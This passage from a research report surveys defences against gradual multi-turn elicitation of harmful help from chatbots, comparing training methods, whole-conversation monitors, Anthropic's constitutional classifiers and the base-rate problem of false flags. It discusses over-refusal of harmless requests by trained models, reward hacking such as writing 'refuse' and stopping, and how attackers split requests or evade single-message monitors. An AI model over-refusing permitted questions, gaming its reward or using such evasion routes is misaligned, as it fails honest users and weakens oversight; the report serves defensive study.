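Ma and colleagues also retrained Llama and Qwen with several earlier defences, using the same conversations for each. The table below gives the results, with the safe rate averaged over the five sets of harmful conversations. The over-refusal columns show how many requests the model refused on XSTest and XSB, two tests made up of harmless requests that look dangerous.

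| Training | Llama: safe rate | Llama: over-refusal (XSTest / XSB) | Qwen: safe rate | Qwen: over-refusal (XSTest / XSB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 60% | 10% / 30% | 46% | 7% / 16% |
| Safe example dialogues | 76% | 14% / 46% | 60% | 18% / 41% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 69% | 10% / 34% | 80% | 26% / 39% |
| Preference training with risk rules (MUSE-D) | 67% | 8% / 33% | 86% | 20% / 41% |
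| Preference training with later turns (MTSA) | 69% | 11% / 37% | 85% | 38% / 54% |
| Reward from the model's own verdicts (SDGO) | 61% | 12% / 31% | 48% | 10% / 16% |
| Separating internal activity (X-Boundary) | 86% | 17% / 50% | 65% | 19% / 49% |
| Explicit decision, rule as judge | 90% | 20% / 54% | 93% | 26% / 57% |
| Explicit decision, model as judge | 93% | 22% / 50% | 88% | 17% / 43% |

The simplest remedy is to train the model on examples of good long conversations. Ma and colleagues had each model write refusals to the harmful turns and helpful replies to the harmless ones, then trained it on those responses. The safe rate rose by about 15 points on both models, but refusals of harmless XSB requests rose by 16 points on Llama and 25 on Qwen, a poor trade-off. Each example shows a refusal at one point in one conversation, and the model evidently learns a broader and cruder rule than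 the trainers wanted.

Preference training gives the model a safe and an unsafe reply to the same conversation and makes the safe one more probable relative to the other. MTSA also uses the rest of the conversation. It takes a turn where the model gave an unsafe reply, substitutes a safe one, continues the conversation, and uses the difference in outcomes as the training signal. In principle this suits gradual elicitation, because the harm from a careless answer on turn four may not show until turn eight. On Qwen, MTSA raised the safe rate from 46% to 85%, while ordinary preference training raised it to 80%. However, the model refused 38% of the harmless XSTest requests after MTSA, compared with 26% after ordinary preference training. On Llama, the two methods scored about the same.

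X-Boundary trains a model to separate harmful from harmless content internally. It changes the activity inside the model that accompanies harmful text, so that the model can no longer build on it, and penalizes disturbing the activity that accompanies harmless text. Llama's safe rate rose to 86%, the best of the earlier methods, but Qwen improved much less. Llama also refused half of the harmless XSB requests, up from 30%, so the separation was imprecise.

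Ma and colleagues built the winning method and also ran the comparison, so these figures can't be treated as neutral. They do seem to have tried to be fair. On Qwen, four of the rival defences initially had no measurable effect, and they adjusted each one until it worked. X-Boundary failed partly because Qwen's internal activity is about eighteen times as large as Llama's, so the penalty for disturbing harmless text overwhelmed everything else. A developer who copied the published settings to a new model could believe a defence was working when it had no effect.

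Every method also had drawbacks in other experiments. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared training on example replies, training on written reasoning that justifies the safety decision, and a form of preference training, using three models that included Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Each method failed to do at least one of three things: spread refusals across many of the model's components, keep its general ability intact, and allow small corrections afterwards.

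Work on models that read images as well as text has gone furthest in rewarding the model turn by turn. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) describes a method that first teaches the model a pattern for refusing with reasons. It then uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), with separate scores for harmlessness and helpfulness that depend on the turn. On LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the method improved safety by 19% and helpfulness by 32% over the original model. Competing methods often scored below the original, partly because the scoring rated bare refusals below explained ones, and they showed signs of over-refusal. The gains on LLaVA-NeXT were also easier to achieve because the model was old and poorly protected.

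### Making the model commit to a decision

Ma and colleagues' method, ShallowDefend, builds on the finding that the opening of a reply determines most of what follows. They put a decision in the opening instead of trying to make safety training reach deeper into the reply. Before every reply, the model writes a line assessing what the user really wants and whether helping could cause real harm, then a line with a single label, comply or refuse. Since each word the model writes depends on the words before it, the label strongly affects the reply.

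The label also makes training cheap. Ma and colleagues built the harmful conversations from known harmful requests, using five styles of gradual attack, and took the harmless ones from a public collection of ordinary chats. They matched the two kinds in form and length, so that the model couldn't tell them apart by counting turns, and mixed them equally. They therefore knew the right label for every conversation in advance. In the simplest version the reward is

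R = 1 if the final label is correct and a reply follows it; otherwise R = 0

A few lines of code can check this, whereas most rival methods need another model to judge whether a reply is safe, so that model's mistakes affect the results. Ma and colleagues also tried using a separate classifier to judge the final reply, which allows a third label for redirecting the user to something safe.

During training, the model goes through each scripted conversation sixteen times. Training strengthens whatever the model did in the runs that scored above the average for that conversation, so the model learns nothing from a conversation if all sixteen runs end with the same label. The researchers also had to block two ways of cheating. A model could collect the reward by writing "refuse" and then stopping, so the rule requires a reply. It could also write very long answers to the easy early questions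 and run out of space before the hard one, so each reply has a limit of 2,048 tokens.

The training worked well on the tests that Ma and colleagues chose. Judged by the rule, the average safe rate rose from 59.9% to 90.4% on Llama and from 46.1% to 93.4% on Qwen. Telling the untrained models to use the same format raised the rates to 66.3% and 71.8%, so the training accounted for most of Llama's gain and slightly less than half of Qwen's. The trained models did much worse on the human-written conversations. Llama's safe rate rose from 38.0% to 58.5%, so people still got through about two times in five. Qwen's rose from 22.3% to 75.2%, but its lead over MTSA was small enough to be chance.

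Further experiments confirmed that the label matters. When the researchers kept the assessment but removed the decision line from Llama's format, safety fell on every set of conversations, and on the human-written set Llama became less safe than the undefended model. Removing the assessment and keeping the decision reduced safety far less. When the researchers manually changed the label to "refuse", even the untrained models gave safe replies every time. Changing it to "comply" made the untrained models much less safe, but the trained models remained far safer than the untrained ones, so the training had affected the replies as well as the labels.

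Anthropic found something similar in self-harm tests that checked whether Claude Sonnet 5 would act on a sign of distress from earlier in the conversation. Sonnet 5 detected the risk about as often as the older Sonnet 4.6 but was less consistent at acting on it later, and more often gave details it should have withheld. Recognising danger is evidently a separate skill from acting on it, and ShallowDefend trains models to act on it.

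The method rewards only the final turn, which concentrates the training on the difficult part of the conversation. When Ma and colleagues instead spread the reward across all the turns, Llama refused fewer harmless requests but became much less safe, apparently because most turns in such conversations are harmless and complying is usually the right answer.

It also means that nobody marks the earlier replies. The tests have the same gap, since the judges checked only whether the final reply gave the harmful help. A model that answered six useful questions and then refused the seventh would count as safe, even if the six answers had already given the user most of what he needed. That is a large omission for gradual elicitation. ShallowDefend's results are good evidence that a model can learn to refuse the explicit request at the end of a slow build-up, but weak evidence about harm spread over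 the whole exchange.

The test conversations were also fixed scripts, so after a refusal the simulated user went on to the next scripted message. A real person would try to find out what had caused the refusal and try another approach. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test users who adapt. The training conversations also had no more than seven turns, and a real user with a few hours to spare could continue for much longer.

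These refusals may not last, because the model decides afresh on each turn and can refuse on turn four but comply on turn five. Its earlier labels stay in the text it reads, so a past refusal should make it more likely to refuse again, just as past help makes an undefended model more likely to keep helping. However, Ma and colleagues did not measure how often a model reversed itself.

The training also increased over-refusal. With the rule as judge, the share of harmless XSB requests refused rose from 30% to 54% for Llama and from 16% to 57% for Qwen. Scores on six standard tests of general ability hardly changed, but these tests bypass the chat format in which the safety training operates, so they would be unlikely to show a loss. Using a larger share of harmless examples in the training conversations reduced over-refusal only slightly, and using a larger share of harmful ones made it much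 worse.

Suppose, as before, that one user in 10,000 means harm, and that everyone asks questions like those in XSB. Llama's training would stop about 0.3 more harmful conversations per 10,000 users and turn away about 2,400 more honest people, or roughly 8,000 for each harmful conversation stopped. This estimate is too pessimistic for ordinary use, because XSB's writers chose questions that look suspicious, but questions about guns often look suspicious too. A company might accept this tradeoff for questions about nerve agents, but it would be foolish to accept it for hunters' questions about jammed rifles.

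Commercial developers report much smaller increases in refusals of harmless requests. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Sonnet 5 raised concerns earlier than Sonnet 4.6, for example by asking what the work was for before starting it. Sonnet 4.6 more often helped step by step until something plainly harmful came up. Across all topics, without the system prompt, Sonnet 5 refused 0.59% of harmless requests, compared with 0.40% for Sonnet 4.6. The increase was concentrated in questions about explosives, including ones about safety procedures and regulations, so even a small overall increase can mostly affect people with legitimate questions about dangerous things.

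### Judging the user or judging the reply

ShallowDefend has the model judge the user's intent. OpenAI's safe-completion training instead focuses on what the reply would enable, which matters when the user is lying. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* compares two requests for exactly the same technical details to illustrate the problem with judging intent. The older model, o3, refused the more suspiciously worded request and answered the neutral one in full. A user can get past a model like that by learning to sound neutral, which is most of what gradual elicitation involves.

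Safe-completion training scores each reply for helpfulness, h, and safety, s, both from 0 to 1, and multiplies them:

r = h × s

In an invented example, a complete and dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A reply that explains the law and the general principles might score 0.5 and 1, for a reward of 0.5. The model therefore learns to be as helpful as it can while staying safe. A refusal also earns more if it suggests a safe alternative.

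OpenAI also changed its criterion for refusing. Its older policy was to refuse requests that sought or closely resembled instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new policy, the model should refuse if its reply would make harm materially easier, through detailed procedures, troubleshooting or similar support. It can give a broad overview of how car thieves operate but not a working method for stealing a car.

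To separate the effect of safe-completion training from other differences between o3 and GPT-5, OpenAI trained two otherwise matched models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. It tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others, though it did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for illicit help. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of its replies safe, against 87% for the refusing model. They found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

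The production models showed a bigger difference. GPT-5 was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders judged some replies from each model unsafe. Of those unsafe replies, 14.7% of GPT-5's could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Making failures milder especially helps against a patient user, because he can collect less harmful information from them.

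But OpenAI reported these results by topic and apparent intent, not by conversation length. The reward also applies to one reply at a time, so thirty replies that are each safe on their own all earn full marks, even if they are harmful together. Judging the reply therefore makes a false story less effective, but by itself it gives no protection against a user who never makes a request that is unsafe on its own.

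By contrast, a model that judges the user's intent on every turn can in principle notice where a conversation is heading before any reply becomes dangerous. But when honest and harmful users ask the same questions, the table above suggests that it wrongly refuses the honest users too.

For gradual elicitation, the better test is probably the cumulative one that Glukhov and his co-authors hope for. A developer could train for it by scoring all the replies in a conversation as if they were one document. This would keep the focus on content, so charm and cover stories would count for little, and it would still catch replies that are dangerous when combined. The drawback is that a gunsmith deep in a long technical discussion would find the chatbot growing vaguer. Sonnet 5 already behaves a little like this in some areas. In tests on surveillance, it drew up a scheme for profiling people when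 asked, then declined to apply it to actual social media posts.

In practice the companies mix the two approaches. OpenAI's policy has the model disengage if a user openly states a harmful purpose, even when the information would otherwise be allowed. OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as high risk, so what the model will answer now depends partly on evidence about the user. OpenAI says Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessor. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a further compromise, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it writes so that it still refuses the same requests but explains why and offers something constructive.

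Anthropic's approach to weapons requests depends largely on what is being requested. In Claude's system prompt, Anthropic instructs it to decline technical details that would help someone make a weapon "regardless of how the request is framed", and not to justify answering on the grounds that the information is public or the user is probably a researcher. This rule is easy to apply on the fortieth turn because it doesn't depend on what the model thinks of the user by then. It also means that real researchers can't get an exception by explaining themselves.

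## Experiments on monitors that read the whole conversation

Anthropic's fixed rule still depends on the model applying it late in a long conversation. A monitor is a separate program, so it can enforce the rule even after the model stops following it, and the company can adjust the monitor without retraining the model. Recent experiments suggest that a monitor that reads the whole conversation catches many gradual attacks that a single-message monitor misses, but that false alarms will be a worse problem in real use than most published figures imply.

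### How suspicion carries forward

On each turn, a conversation-level monitor reads some part of the conversation, turns it into a score, combines that score with what it kept from earlier turns, and compares the result with a threshold. The simplest way to combine them is a running score:

s_t = a × s_(t−1) + x_t

Here x_t is the score for the latest turn, s_t is the running score after it, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old score carries over. The running score depends only on the latest turn if a is 0, and the old score carries over in full if a is 1.

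Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.8 and the threshold is 1. A user sends five messages that each score 0.3, too low to justify refusing any one of them. His running score goes 0.30, 0.54, 0.73, 0.89, 1.01, and the monitor flags him on the fifth turn. Another user sends one such message and then three harmless ones about growing tomatoes, and his score drops to 0.15.

This forgetting protects honest users, but it also helps patient attackers. If every message scores x, the running score levels off at x / (1 − a), which is 5x here, so somebody whose messages all score below 0.2 will never reach the threshold. Setting a to 1 would prevent this, but a hunter whose questions score 0.05 each would then be flagged on his twentieth question. CUSUM, a method from industrial quality control, subtracts the expected score from each message's score, so that only the excess adds up. To use it,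 a company would have to decide what score is normal for a conversation about rifles.

Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, points out that a running average of message scores fails. If every message scores 0.5, the average stays at 0.5 however many there are, so it never reaches a threshold of 0.7. Corll's formula starts with the highest single score, adds as much as 0.45 depending on the share of messages that looked suspicious, and adds more if they looked suspicious in different ways. A conversation of four messages at 0.5 then scores 0.95, while one with a single suspicious message out of four, at 0.3, scores 0.41.

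On 10,654 conversations, 588 of them attacks, Corll's formula caught 90.8% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless conversations. However, the message scores came from lists of telltale phrases, and Corll had built nearly all the attacks from sentences containing such phrases. The formula caught no attacks in two other collections, one of gradual escalation in innocent language and one of social engineering, because their messages all scored zero.

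The 90.8% catch rate also depends partly on the scoring arithmetic. When Corll raised the weight on persistence from 0.375 to 0.4, the catch rate rose from 77.4% to 89.8%, because a group of attacks had scored just below the threshold.

Other designs track how the conversation changes instead of using phrase lists. *HoloAegis* (2026) describes a monitor that represents the conversation as a list of numbers and keeps a fast and a slow running average of it. The monitor raises an alert when the two averages drift too far apart. A sudden change of subject should trigger an alert, but a slow enough change would move both averages together, so the monitor could miss a user practising gradual elicitation.

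In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) track how far the conversation has drifted from its opening, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the chatbot has started refusing less often. They measure success by the chance that a monitor rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless conversation. Random guessing would score 0.5. A simple weighted sum of the three signals scored about 0.60. A small trained network scored 0.919 on 972 conversations from human sources, although its training conversations were all artificial.

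They also found that every attack in an older test collection had three user messages and every harmless conversation had one, so a program could get a perfect score just by counting messages. Ozmen and Majumdar's classifiers benefited from the same kind of shortcut, which probably inflates other published results too.

### Adding history to the latest message

*THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete test of a running score in a working defence. The system needs no training. It asks a language model for several separate judgements and combines them with a formula.

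On each turn, the system gives the latest message a risk score R from 1 to 5. It also judges whether the conversation so far looks like a build-up to something harmful, and in doubtful cases it checks whether the chatbot's own reply could help somebody do harm. The last two judgements take effect on the next turn, when they combine into a history term H:

F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × H

History counts in full when the latest message looks harmless (R = 1) and not at all when the message already has the highest score (R = 5). The system also adds a penalty if the score has gone three turns without falling. If F is 2 or below, the chatbot answers normally. Between 2 and 3.5 it answers under extra safety instructions, and above 3.5 it refuses. For example, a message with an R of 3 would get an answer under extra safety instructions without the history, but an H of 1.5 raises F to 3.75 and the chatbot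 refuses.

The researchers tested THRD on two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, against two programs that plan an attack over several turns. Without a defence, the programs got harmful answers for 73–100% of their requests. With THRD, they got them for 0.2–4%. Two rival defences that judged each turn separately did nearly as well against one of the programs, but the other program got past them 17.5–86% of the time. The advantage of reading the whole conversation therefore depends on how the attack works and can be very large.

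In one set of tests with Llama, attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time against the full system, 26% without the part that reads the history, and 17% without the part that checks the chatbot's replies. Shuffling the earlier turns made little difference, so the system seems to depend more on what came up in the conversation than on the order.

These attacks lasted at most seven turns, and THRD stopped nearly all of them within the first three. Ma, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a slower attack would be harder to catch. On a single graphics card, THRD also added about 15 seconds per turn on Qwen and 22 on Llama, mostly to reread the conversation. Few people would tolerate this delay in a chatbot, though a company with more hardware could presumably shorten it considerably.

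### Reading long conversations cheaply

Rereading a conversation takes a lot of computation because a standard language model compares every token with every other token. A conversation of 24 turns with 256 tokens each has 6,144 tokens, which requires about 38 million comparisons in every layer. Comparing tokens only within their own turns would take about 1.6 million.

Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, built a monitor that uses this saving. One network reads each turn separately and produces a summary of the turn and a more detailed record of every token. A smaller network then compares the summaries, looks up the detailed record where needed, and estimates the probability that the conversation is an attack. The monitor flags the conversation if the probability is above a half.

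They trained it on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others. It caught 92.1% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the harmless conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, used as a monitor for comparison, caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8%. When they replaced the smaller network with a plain average of the summaries, the catch rate fell to 75.6%. This is the problem Corll described with averages, where a few suspicious turns get lost among many harmless ones.

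In exchange for this saving, the monitor keeps only the latest 24 turns, so it would miss a threat that a user made on turn three of a fifty-turn conversation. It also cuts each turn to 256 tokens, or perhaps 190 words, which is shorter than many chatbot answers to technical questions. Only about 4% of the attacks in its training data split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions, the pattern that matters most for gradual elicitation. The results are for complete conversations without the last reply, so they don't show how early the monitor would have stepped in.

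Reading more of the conversation does not always help. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) adapted GradSafe, a detector designed for single messages. GradSafe pairs a message with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient, which is how training would change the model's parameters to make that reply more likely. Harmful requests tend to produce similar gradients, so the closer a message's gradient is to the typical harmful one, the more suspicious the message. Sheta and colleagues scored groups of one to seven consecutive user messages and gave the conversation the highest of those scores. They also tried scoring all the messages together.

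The detector did much worse when the harmless conversations were real than when they were artificial. Using groups of three messages, it had a ranking score of 0.98 at separating 537 human-written attacks from 183 artificial harmless chats. The score fell to 0.76 when the researchers replaced the artificial chats with 2,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. A threshold that had wrongly flagged 9% of the artificial chats flagged 91% of the real ones. The artificial users mostly asked for recipes, while real users write about upsetting things, play roles and ask odd questions.

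With Llama-3.1-8B, the ranking score fell as the groups of messages got longer, from 0.81 on single messages to 0.74 on all of them together, probably because the harmless messages diluted the signal from the harmful ones. With Qwen2.5-7B, longer groups scored higher, but every version was close to chance.

The detector did worst on the attacks most like gradual elicitation. Sheta and colleagues used a program that escalates step by step to produce 149 successful attacks on Llama. The ranking score was 0.50 on single messages and about 0.31 on groups of three, where the detector rated the attackers as less suspicious than ordinary users. The attackers' messages were calm and formal, and the harmful material appeared in the chatbot's replies, which the detector did not read.

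This result is compatible with the better results from Hu and THRD. GradSafe mixes all the text into a single measurement, whereas Hu's network can give more weight to the turns that matter. THRD lost much of its protection when it stopped checking replies. A company that wants to catch gradual elicitation should probably have its monitor read both sides of the conversation, and should set the threshold using real conversations from its own users.

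### Requests split into parts

In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues took harmful tasks for AI agents, split each into a series of innocent-looking requests, and built lightweight monitors that reread the series so far after every message. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi retested the idea in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), using 582 harmful series and 583 harmless ones. Each harmful series had between three and thirteen requests, and an open-weight model filled in the agent's side of the conversation.

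When each monitor could flag up to 10% of the harmless series, one that read only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful series, while one that read everything so far caught 96%. This supports reading the whole conversation, although a 10% false alarm rate is far higher than a company would accept.

Pramod and colleagues then tested whether the monitors flagged at the right time. They counted a flag as well timed only if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the step that completed the task. The monitor that read everything met this standard on 17% of the harmful series, and the best monitor on about 50%. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. Many were only slightly early, since allowing flags up to four messages early raised the scores by 14 to 27 points.

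An early flag can be a mistake even when the user turns out to have bad intentions, because the monitor will also flag honest users whose conversations reach the same point and then stay harmless.

Pramod and colleagues also made copies of the harmful series in which the agent refused. Most of the monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies, even when the agent had refused at the first harmful step. The researchers count these flags as false alarms because no harm followed. That is fair when a company is deciding whether to block a reply, since there is nothing left to block, but a refused attempt is still useful evidence when the company is deciding whether to look at the user's account.

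### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has paid people to attack its monitors. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design. Staff list, in ordinary language, what the chatbot may and may not help with. For example, it may explain high-school chemistry, but not how to scale up production of restricted chemicals. They call this list a constitution, though it is separate from the document that describes Claude's character. A language model then writes thousands of example messages and replies for each item, and Anthropic trains two monitors on them.

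One monitor reads the user's input. The other reads the reply as the chatbot writes it and, after every token, estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system cuts the reply off.

To test a prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a dangerous subject. The ten test questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). Some tried escalating gradually or splitting a question into innocent-looking parts. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a method that got answers to all ten questions, even when Anthropic counted any answer with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.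 Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that participants in a bug bounty on the system did find one universal jailbreak, perhaps because the paper counts a later round of testing.

The prototype was very hard to get past, but it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic.

Sharma and colleagues then made a practical version, with a longer list of harmless subjects, different thresholds and smaller models. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it blocked more than 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. On 5,000 real conversations it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. People did not attack this version, so the thousands of hours of human testing are not direct evidence that it works.

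In the original design, each monitor saw only half of the exchange, so some testers got the chatbot to write replies that looked harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore used one monitor that reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it. Testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. A weakness was serious if it got past the safeguards on more than five of eight test questions. The new rate is about half the old one, but the counts are so small that testers would find two or fewer weaknesses about one time in five even if the new monitor were no better.

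The monitor that read the whole conversation took 50% more computing to run, so Anthropic reduced the computing in stages. In the final version, a simple program called a probe reads the chatbot's internal activity as it writes. The chatbot produces this activity anyway, so reading it takes almost no extra computing. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger monitor, and a weighted average of their scores determines whether the reply is stopped. The final version added about 3.5% as much computing as the old design did.

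Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break this version over about 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours, but no method that got it to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. Anthropic also ran the monitor silently on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic for a month, and it would have refused 0.05% of queries. These are the best published results for a monitor in commercial use. A determined expert could still get past it, because specialists outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in the intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

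The probe also uses a running score, but it averages its readings over the tokens of a reply so that one alarming word won't stop a harmless answer. As Corll's argument shows, an average like this doesn't add up evidence over thirty mild answers. The system takes earlier turns into account only by reading them, and whether it would stop the thirtieth answer depends on whether its training examples included similar cases.

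### Would this work for guns?

The method would probably work for other weapons too. Anthropic has already adapted it to chemical weapons by writing a new list of permitted and forbidden content and retraining, and a company could do the same for home-made guns. Its list might permit questions about the law, history, safety and routine repairs, and forbid working instructions for making an untraceable gun. Adding another subject to a probe should require few extra resources.

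The published error rates probably would not transfer. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms increased more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and a refusal rate for all traffic can hide this. Suppose that 10,000 of every million conversations concern guns, and that a gun monitor wrongly stops 5% of those and nothing else. It would stop 500 conversations, or 0.05% of the total, which matches Anthropic's result, even though it would wrongly refuse one in twenty people asking about guns.

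The security benefit would also be smaller. Sharma and colleagues reason that making a chemical weapon takes many steps and that a beginner needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Their most successful tester got detailed answers to six questions out of ten. A user who needed a detailed answer for every step, and had a 60% chance of getting each one, would complete a ten-step process 0.6% of the time and a three-step process 22% of the time. The protection shrinks further if he can look up the missing steps elsewhere, as people generally can with guns.

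A gun monitor could still be worth having. It would mainly block people who want one place to answer all their questions and fix their mistakes, and some of them would give up. But a company would need to test it with gunsmiths and hunters as well as attackers, and nobody seems to have published such a test.

### Most flags are wrong

Even a very accurate monitor will mostly flag innocent people if attackers are rare. Suppose that one in 10,000 conversations is malicious, as in earlier examples, and that a monitor catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Out of 1,000,000 conversations, it flags 95 of the 100 malicious ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags are right.

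The monitors in the experiments would do worse. The table below applies their published error rates to the same million conversations. The experiments tested each monitor against different attacks, so the table does not show which monitor is best.

| Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged | False flags per million | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95% | 0.5% | 5,000 | 1.9% |
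| Corll: phrase lists and running score | 90.8% | 1.2% | 12,000 | 0.75% |
| Hu and colleagues: trained network | 92.1% | 2.8% | 28,000 | 0.33% |
| Hu and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.7 as monitor | 78.3% | 5.8% | 58,000 | 0.13% |
| Pramod and colleagues: monitor that rereads everything | 95.6% | 10% | 100,000 | 0.10% |

The problem doesn't show up in test collections because they contain so many attacks. In the collection Hu and colleagues used, 42% of the conversations were attacks, and 96% of the monitor's flags were right. With the same error rates, about one flag in 300 would be right on the imaginary million.

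Catching more attackers would barely raise the share of flags that are right. Even if the monitor in the example caught all 100 attackers, less than 2% of its flags would be right. For half of them to be right, it could mistakenly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless conversations. Anthropic's newest system comes closest to that rate, with 500 flags per million queries. If each query counted as a conversation and 95 of those flags were right, about four in five would still be wrong.

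One partial remedy is to check each flag again with a better monitor, as Anthropic does. If the second monitor kept 95% of the correct flags in the example and threw out 95% of the false ones, about 90 correct flags and 250 false ones would remain, so more than a quarter would be correct. This works only if the two monitors make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues combine a probe with a separate monitor because they found that the mistakes of these two overlap less than those of two separate monitors. On gun questions, though, both would probably wrongly flag the same gunsmith.

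### What to do after a flag

A company therefore has to choose a response that it can bear to apply mostly to innocent people.

The mildest response to a flag is a single refusal. Someone flagged by mistake loses one answer and can reword the question or move on. Someone with bad intentions can do the same, and also learns roughly what gets flagged.

To make a refusal last, the system records outside the model that the conversation has crossed the threshold, and checks this record before every later reply. The model no longer decides on each turn whether to refuse, so a user cannot get around the refusal by changing the subject, apologising or explaining that he was writing a novel. In THRD, one high score makes the system refuse everything else in the conversation.

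Ma, Xu and colleagues tested lasting refusal by removing it, which raised the attack success rate on Llama from 1.6% to 5.2%. Some attackers therefore succeeded after a refusal when the system let them try again. Lasting refusal cut successful attacks by about two thirds, although the rest of the system stopped most attacks without it.

They did not measure how lasting refusals affect honest users. Their test for over-refusal used single questions, and a lasting refusal only makes a difference from the next question on. The harm could be considerable. Suppose a monitor has an independent 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging each turn of a thirty-turn conversation. With single refusals, an honest user loses 0.15 answers on average. With lasting refusals, he has a 14% chance of losing the rest of the conversation and loses 2.2 answers on average, about fifteen times as many.

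The researchers concede that a lasting refusal may be too strict for a general-purpose chatbot and suggest two ways to let a conversation recover. The chatbot could refuse only on the dangerous subject, so that a user who had asked about guns could still get help with a tax return. Or the running score could decay, so that the refusal expired after enough harmless turns, but a patient attacker could wait it out. No one has published a test of either version against attackers who adapt, and both would be worth testing before anyone adopts the strict version. Prosecutors have called for a crisis protocol that users cannot undo, which would be closer to the strict version.

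Ending the chat has much the same effect as refusing everything in it. Either way, a wrongly flagged user or an attacker can start a new chat and lose only the earlier context, unless the company carries information over. OpenAI's safety summaries would do that for some signs of violence. None of these experiments tested ending the chat as a separate response.

Mishra and colleagues list gentler options, such as showing a warning, adding a small delay or obstacle, making a log entry, or switching to stricter rules. Their claims are about the scoring, not how users react. A mistaken warning barely inconveniences an honest user, so a company could tolerate thousands of them. Warnings might also deter half-serious users, though this is a guess.

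Human review can correct a monitor's mistakes, because people are better at telling a thriller writer from a man planning a shooting than a threshold is. But at ten minutes each, the example's 5,095 flags per million conversations would take about 850 hours to read. Reviewers who see more than fifty harmless conversations for each harmful one may also stop reading carefully. Review is more practical if a better monitor first removes most of the false flags. None of these experiments measured how accurate the reviewers would be.

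*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* partly tests account-level enforcement, using a monitor that keeps a running score across many users. The monitor groups each new request with similar earlier ones from other accounts. Once a group contains enough mildly suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse the new one. In simulated cyberattacks, the monitor caught misuse about 30% earlier than monitors that looked at one conversation at a time, and it added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. It also caught some ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused them on different accounts.

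The monitor's advantage shrank as the amount of harmless traffic grew. The researchers tested at most 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, whereas the example above has 10,000. Monitoring conversations about guns would be harder still, because thousands of honest owners ask similar questions and the monitor would group them with the few people it was meant to catch.

The test measured refusals, so it provides no evidence about bans. A mistaken ban can harm an honest user more than any other error. He may lose his saved work and access to other services as well as the conversation, and his remedy is to appeal to the company that banned him. A ban may barely hinder an attacker if he can open a second account. A company should therefore probably require much stronger evidence for a ban than for a refusal, such as several flagged conversations that a person has read.

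## Tests of public chatbots by reporters and campaigners

Only the companies know how often their monitors and account checks intervene, but anyone can open an account and test what gets through. Such a test covers all the layers at once, including the trained model, its hidden instructions, the monitors and the staff who review accounts. Between late 2025 and the spring of 2026, campaigners, reporters and a US government watchdog posed as people planning attacks, and most of the chatbots they tried helped them. The tests were small, and few concerned making weapons.

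### Ten chatbots and two invented boys

CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns against online abuse, published *Killer Apps* in March 2026. They had tested ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, and two companion chatbots, Character.AI and Replika. They ran the tests in November and December 2025 through accounts registered to 13-year-old boys, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

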